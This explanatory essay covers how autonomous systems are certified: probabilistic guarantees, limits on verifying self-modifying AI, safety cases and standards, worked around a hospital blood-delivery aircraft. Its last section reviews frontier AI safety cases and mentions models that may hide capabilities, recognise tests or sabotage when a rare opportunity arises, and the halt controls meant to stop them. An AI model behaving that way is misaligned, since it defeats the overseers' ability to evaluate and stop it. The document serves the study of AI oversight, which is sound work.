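The simplest solution is to set a time limit. Over a service life of 10,000 flights, a failure chance of one in a million per flight lowers the chance that every flight is safe only from 100% to 99%, so a small error in the estimate no longer changes the answer completely. But a learnable goal can still take too many flights to learn. By the clean-run formula, it takes about three million safe flights to show that the failure chance is at most one in a million.

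Knowing a minimum probability for every event that can happen also helps. If the minimum is 1%, then 299 attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that failure is impossible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses such a minimum in an algorithm for goals of the form "eventually reach". With probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. Engineers may know the minimum from the design of a board game or a digital circuit, but they usually don't know it for an aircraft, where a motor might fail once in 100,000 flights and other failures could be rarer still. Alur and colleagues mention another method for engineers who know which events are possible but not how likely they are.

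Discounting gives events less weight the later they happen. Small errors in the probabilities then matter little, and efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. But the system may neglect slow damage. With a discount of 1% per flight, a crash 500 flights from now counts for less than 1% of a crash today, so a policy that wears out the motors could still score well. A discount closer to zero reduces this problem, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close it must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

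A learner can also report whatever bound on its shortfall it can justify in the time available, which Yang and colleagues call a "best-effort guarantee". This guarantee may be useless, since the bound could be as loose as 100 percentage points, which every policy satisfies.

Guarantees over unlimited time are still possible when they rest on limits on disturbances instead of samples alone. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that, under bounded disturbances and some technical conditions, a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that no permitted disturbance can push it out of. The recoverable states in the Simplex architecture are such a set, as long as disturbances stay within the limits the designers assumed.

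### Whether anyone can certify a general, changing system

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will stay safe, and that better engineering will not change this. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

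No checker can be right about the safety of every possible autopilot. An autopilot could run another program, X, before take-off and then fly at the nearest person if X ever finishes. This autopilot is safe if and only if X never finishes, so a checker that was right about every autopilot could tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to the property that a system is safe before its next self-modification if and only if it is safe afterwards. For broad kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide this property for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Supervision by a second AI system would not help, because a weaker supervisor misses some behaviour and an equally capable one needs certification too. Testing cannot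 guarantee safety either, because for any fixed schedule of finitely many test cases per version, one can construct a series of programs that behave correctly on those cases and badly elsewhere.

The theorems apply only to checkers that must be right about every program. An engineer needs a proof about one program and can design that program to make the proof easy. The autopilot above is impossible to judge in general only because it contains an arbitrary program, and engineers can refuse to include one. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker, which will reject some safe programs but accept only safe ones.

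The same reply works for systems that change, because only the part that the proof depends on has to stay fixed. Suppose the blood aircraft can rewrite its route planner repeatedly but cannot change the monitor or the backup controller. The clearance proof then holds for every future version of the planner, as in any Simplex design, even though the aircraft's behaviour keeps changing.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this. The paper states that one fixed, finite system is decidable, though checking it may take impractically long, and that the result about self-modification need not apply if designers permit only a fixed set of changes. In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed restricting AI to machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate would have to cover every finite configuration the system might become. That objection is strong only if the system can become any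 of them. The remaining disagreement is about how much ability a system loses when its designers restrict its changes, which the theorems do not measure.

The result about tests also applies only to test cases fixed in advance, because the bad programs are built around those cases. If inspectors choose 299 cases at random after the program is finished, a program that is wrong on 1% of cases has only a 5% chance of passing them all, though very rare errors can still get through.

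The argument rules out a universal safety checker that is correct for every AI system, but it is a poor reason to give up on guarantees for particular systems. For a general AI system, the larger problem is usually that nobody can write down what "safe" means across everything it might do. Engineers have to solve that before decidability matters.

### Certifying in stages

Even a good certificate for one version and one setting goes out of date. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose dynamic certification, in which regulators keep revising the list of permitted uses and contexts as evidence accumulates. They compare it to the approval of medicines in the United States, where the regulator first permits a drug for limited uses under close oversight and widens the permission later. The proposal has three stages:

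| Stage | Purpose | Example for the blood aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase testing | Check that the parts work as intended, and build a model of the system | Calculate landing success with different gusts and fog |
| Transitional testing | Look for failures in real surroundings under close control | Fly without samples at a closed site on gusty days |
| Confirmatory testing | Measure reliability in permitted use, and find where users and designers disagree about success | Carry samples on one route in daylight, with staff monitoring each flight |

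A system can also return to an earlier stage. In the delivery-drone example, if tests show that losing and regaining the connection are not equally likely after all, the designers return to the model, recalculate the chance of success and change the list of places where the drone may fly.

This is more practical than asking for one certificate that covers everything, and engineers can use the model to find which tests would be most informative. But the drone example is a small grid, so it does not show how well the process would work for a regulator with hundreds of products. A permission also needs to name the software version. "Version 4, blood samples, first route, daylight, wind up to 10 m/s" is specific enough for an inspector to tell which evidence supports it.

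Each new context also needs its own evidence. To support its 99% delivery claim separately in 20 contexts, the hospital would need 299 on-time flights in each, or 5,980 altogether. Each claim would still have a 5% risk of error, and if all 20 contexts were just short of the target, the chance of wrongly approving at least one would be about 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 600 on-time flights per context. The hospital should therefore add contexts slowly, starting with the ones it needs most.

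Permissions should narrow when conditions change, even if the software stays the same. For example, if a crane goes up beside the first route, flights should be suspended on that route but not on the second.

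## Judging whether the evidence is enough to deploy

The hospital now has a proof about its backup controller, a calculated landing rate, records of test flights and a monitor. It still has to decide whether the aircraft may fly over people. To support that decision, engineers assemble the evidence into a safety case, and a reviewer who did not build the aircraft looks for flaws in the safety case.

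### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated surroundings. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the argument as "defensible", which is apt because the reviewer's job is to attack it. For one requirement of the blood aircraft, the parts might be:

- Claim: in flight, the aircraft stays at least 30 m from people.
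- Argument: the monitor hands control to the backup controller early enough, and the backup always stops in time.
- Evidence: a machine-checked proof, and 500 test stops in which braking never fell below the 3 m/s² that the proof assumes.
- Defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the claim if they turned out to be justified: for example, ice on the rotors could weaken the braking.

The supplier can answer a defeater by removing its cause, by showing that it is rare enough, or by admitting it as a remaining risk. For example, forbidding flights in icy weather removes most of the doubt about ice. Forecasts sometimes miss ice, so the aircraft might also test its brakes soon after take-off.

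A defeater can also be a doubt about the evidence. After 500 good stops, the clean-run formula gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of stops are too weak. Whether that is enough depends on how often the aircraft needs the backup.

### The eight stages of SACE

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe how to build such a case while designing the system. SACE comes from the University of York. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and the argument divides this into a claim about operation inside the intended conditions and another about operation outside them. The work has eight stages, which engineers repeat as they learn more:

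1. **Operating context.** Engineers define what the system does by itself, the conditions it works in, and the scenarios it may meet. The right level of detail depends on the hazards. "Wall" is too vague for an office robot because lidar may not detect a translucent one, and a shuttle bus may need "children" and "adults" as separate entries.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They work through each decision the system makes and identify the combinations of circumstances and decisions that could cause harm.
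3. **Safe operating concept.** They write requirements for the behaviour of the whole system. They may also define a reduced operating domain, such as a lower speed limit after a long-range sensor fails.
4. **Safety requirements.** They divide these requirements among the parts of the system, and check at each level that the original intent has survived.
5. **Design.** They justify the design choices at each level.
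6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for dangers that the design itself has introduced, such as a pressure mat that freezes.
7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the system recognises when it is leaving its intended conditions, and that it stays safe when it does.
8. **Verification.** They choose how to check the requirements, carry out the checks and explain why the results are trustworthy.

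The second stage is especially useful for a system that acts on beliefs. Applied to the blood aircraft's landing, it might produce these rows:

| On the pad | What the software believes | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | Hover | Safe while the charge lasts |
| A person | A person | Descend | Someone may be hurt |
| A person | Clear | Descend | Someone may be hurt |
| Clear | A person | Hover | Wasted charge, perhaps a late sample |

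Hawkins and colleagues leave belief out of the definition of a hazardous scenario because they regard it as a possible cause of one. The second and third rows therefore describe the same scenario, in which the aircraft descends towards a person. The exhaustive check of the agent's decisions described earlier rules out the second row but not the third, so a case based only on that check addresses only one of the two causes.

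SACE also requires a separate argument for confidence in important inputs, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. Even if every scenario on the list has a remedy, the list may be incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street. They suggest having experienced people review the list, simulating the scenarios, and checking them against data from systems already in service.

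The guidance covers only work done before deployment, and only single systems, not cooperating fleets. It also assumes that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe", which is hard to do. The UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards for driverless cars, and none won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, and safer than the average driver.

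### What other standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also centres on a safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address, from sensor faults to passenger behaviour, and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also track safety performance indicators in service and correct the case when the indicators contradict it. UL 4600 does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so two products that conform to it may differ a lot in safety.

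Aviation software has a more prescriptive standard, DO-178C. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure, and the stricter levels require more evidence. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if an aircraft descends only when it is over the pad, the pad is clear and the wind is low, four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time.

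This works well for the agent that decides whether to descend but poorly for the neural network that finds people in camera images. The network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few images may execute every line. Its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addressed this gap in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, and in November 2025 it proposed formal specifications based on that work. Developers have to show that the training data are complete and representative for the intended conditions, that the trained model performs well on new data, and that it stays stable when inputs change slightly. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It probably wouldn't cover an aircraft that decides to land unsupervised, but its data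 requirements would be a good starting point.

| Document | Most useful for | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SACE | Building the argument during design | How safe is safe enough? |
| UL 4600 | Finding topics the case has missed | What performance should the product reach? |
| DO-178C | Conventional software, such as the monitor | Are the requirements themselves right? |
| European machine-learning guidance | Learned parts, such as the camera software | What if no person is supervising? |

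The blood aircraft could reasonably use all four.

### A short case for the blood aircraft

The hospital's case might include this claim: "An aircraft running version 4 of the software may carry blood samples on the first route, in daylight and in wind up to 10 m/s. In those conditions, it will come too close to people at most twice per million flight hours, and at least 99% of its flights will arrive within 30 minutes. If conditions worsen during a flight, it will land at a cleared site."

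Each piece of evidence supports part of this:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Assumption it brings | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the monitor and backup controller | The aircraft keeps its distance from people in flight | Braking of at least 3 m/s², position accurate to 2 m | Ice on the rotors, or a position error of 5 m |
| Exhaustive check of the landing agent | The aircraft descends only when it believes the pad is clear | The belief is correct | A porter whom every sensor misses |
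| Model calculation | 99.9% of flights can land within three attempts | Attempts fail independently, and staff cancel flights in fog | Fog that arrives after take-off |
| 299 test flights, all on time | At least 99% of flights arrive on time, with 95% confidence | Later flights resemble the tested ones | Every test flight took place in summer |
| Monitoring of wind and braking in service | The proof's assumptions still hold | The monitor's sensors work, and its warnings leave time to react | A sudden gust far above the warning level |

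The supplier also has to show that the remaining ways of coming too close to people add up to less than the limit. As in the earlier calculation, the primary controller would come too close once in 1,000 hours without the backup, and the engineers put the chance of a flaw in the monitor or backup at one in 1,000. They have fenced the pads and added pressure mats, and each half-hour flight makes one landing approach:

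| How the aircraft could come too close | Calculation | Per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor or backup has a flaw | 1/1,000 per hour × 1/1,000 | 1.0 |
| Braking is too weak | 1/1,000 per hour × 0.6% | 6.0 |
| Both position sensors are wrong together | Estimate from sensor records | 0.2 |
| The camera and mat both miss a person on the pad | 2 per hour × 1/5,000 × 1/200 × 1/20 | 0.1 |
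| Total | | 7.3 |

The case fails because 500 test stops are too few to show that the brakes are reliable enough, though nothing suggests that the brakes are bad. With 5,000 clean stops, the bound would fall to 0.06%, the second row to 0.6 and the total to 1.9. At one stop a minute, 5,000 stops would take only about 83 hours.

More than half of the new total comes from the first row, which depends on a judgement that the monitor and backup are almost certainly free of flaws. A reviewer who thinks the chance of a flaw is one in 500 would get 2.9 and reject the case. The supplier and reviewer should therefore spend most of their time on that judgement and very little on the pressure mat.

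### Faults a reviewer should look for

A common fault is to present a proof about a model as a fact about the world. The supplier may write that the aircraft "cannot come within 30 m of a person" when the engineers proved this only for an aircraft that brakes hard enough and knows where everyone is. The reviewer can add the missing conditions to each such claim, then check the evidence for each condition. A condition about gusts at a hospital rooftop, for example, has little support if the only wind records come from an airport 10 km away.

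Suppliers also present a safety guarantee as evidence that the aircraft will complete its mission, although an aircraft that never delivers anything could meet the guarantee. The reviewer should also ask for the delivery rate and ask what happens to patients when a delivery fails. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an insulin pump, which can harm a patient by not increasing a dose. A late blood sample might also harm a patient by delaying treatment. If so, both the safety case and the contract should cover late delivery.

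Counting the same assumption twice is harder to spot. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the aircraft can cope with the wind at the rooftop. A stability analysis, a landing calculation and a simulation all give favourable results, and each result is five times as likely if the aircraft can cope as if it can't. If the three are independent, the odds rise to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, a probability of over 99%. But if all three take their gust strengths from the same airport record, they will tend to agree even when the record is wrong for the rooftop. In the extreme case they amount to one piece of evidence, and the odds are only 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The reviewer can catch this by listing each assumption once and marking every part of the case that relies on it.

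An average can also be used where a worst case is needed. Suppose the supplier later operates 20 routes with an overall rate of 1.9 close approaches per million hours. If half of the close approaches happen on a route that accounts for only 5% of the flying, the rate there is 19 per million hours, and the people living under that route bear ten times the average risk. Hawkins and colleagues describe a proposal to judge driverless cars in specific scenarios instead of by average performance, partly because this helps to distribute risk fairly. The reviewer should ask for results by route, season and landing pad, though dividing the results this way leaves fewer flights in each group and so weaker evidence.

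### Whether evidence must come before deployment

Some of the evidence in the case can come only from service, because nobody can fly 1.5 million hours before the first delivery and simulations leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. A regulator who requires conclusive evidence before deployment is therefore asking for evidence that only deployment can supply. Topcu and colleagues noted this circularity in 2020 and warned that too strong a requirement may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to later shocks, while too weak a requirement puts the public at immediate risk.

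People who want conclusive evidence before deployment have good reasons. The residents under the route did not volunteer for a test. Once a service is running, its owner has money and reputation at stake and may explain away early warnings. Some failures are also so severe that what we learn from the first one would not make up for the harm.

Supporters of staged deployment reply that the first stage needs much less evidence than the last, because it exposes people to much less risk. Even if the blood aircraft came too close to someone once in 1,000 hours, and one close approach in 20 injured a person, a first stage of 100 flight hours would carry about a 10% chance of a close approach and a 0.5% chance of an injury. The hospital could reduce both by having staff keep people away from the route. Before it starts, it needs to show only that 100 hours are acceptable even if the aircraft is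 much worse than expected, not that the aircraft achieves a rate of two per million hours.

How well this works depends on whether mild failures come before serious ones. If the hospital grounds the fleet after the first close approach, 3,000 hours of flying have a 95% chance of revealing a rate of once in 1,000 hours. For the same chance of revealing a rate of once in 100,000 hours, the fleet must fly 300,000 hours. In both cases the chance of an injury before the fleet stops is just under 5%, because 19 of 20 first close approaches hurt nobody. If every failure were a fatal crash, the same plan would have a 95% chance of killing someone.

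Staged deployment is therefore the better policy for failures that usually have harmless precursors, provided that the owner agrees in advance on what will stop the service. Failures without precursors require strong evidence before deployment. A successful stage is evidence only about the conditions it covered. For example, 10,000 safe hours of daylight flight are little evidence that the first night flight will be safe.

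### How frontier AI developers argue safety

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun to use similar arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour. Requiring the documentation before training continues matters because a model may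 act dangerously before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These stages resemble the hospital's deployment stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors them during staff use, and adds protections against misuse when they are released to the public. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

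A reviewer can treat that last measure like any row of the hospital's table. It supports the claim that staff can stop a misbehaving model before it does serious harm, assuming that somebody notices the misbehaviour and that 35 seconds is soon enough. If a job runs 1,000 agents that each take one action a second, they take 35,000 actions between the order and the halt. How much harm those actions could do depends on what the agents can reach, so the claim also relies on the isolation.

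Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a full safety case. It argues that the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is low. Its eight main claims include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. It also lists defeaters under "limitations". One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken the claims about both hidden capabilities and unnoticed misalignment, so a reviewer should not treat the two as independent.

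METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

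The reason for agreeing that the evidence is enough to deploy matters as much as the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of being severely misaligned without anyone knowing, that safeguards would fail to contain it 40% of the time, and that it has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is 0.008%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the product is 0.4%, 50 times as high. An argument based on limited capabilities therefore stops holding as capabilities grow, and developers need better evidence about alignment and safeguards before that happens.

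Field evidence already influences these judgements. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. That evidence can reasonably inform a decision to keep the model in use, but it came too late for the decision to release it. A few weeks without major incidents are also weak evidence about a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity for sabotage arises.

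Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much greater access to the company's data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

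Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's report has a clear structure, but nobody could easily refute a claim that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The hospital's supplier has committed to a rate of two close approaches per million hours, and a reviewer can show that 500 test stops do not support it. AI developers may not yet be able to justify such numbers, but they could state, for each claim, which test result or incident would make them withdraw it and what they would then stop doing.
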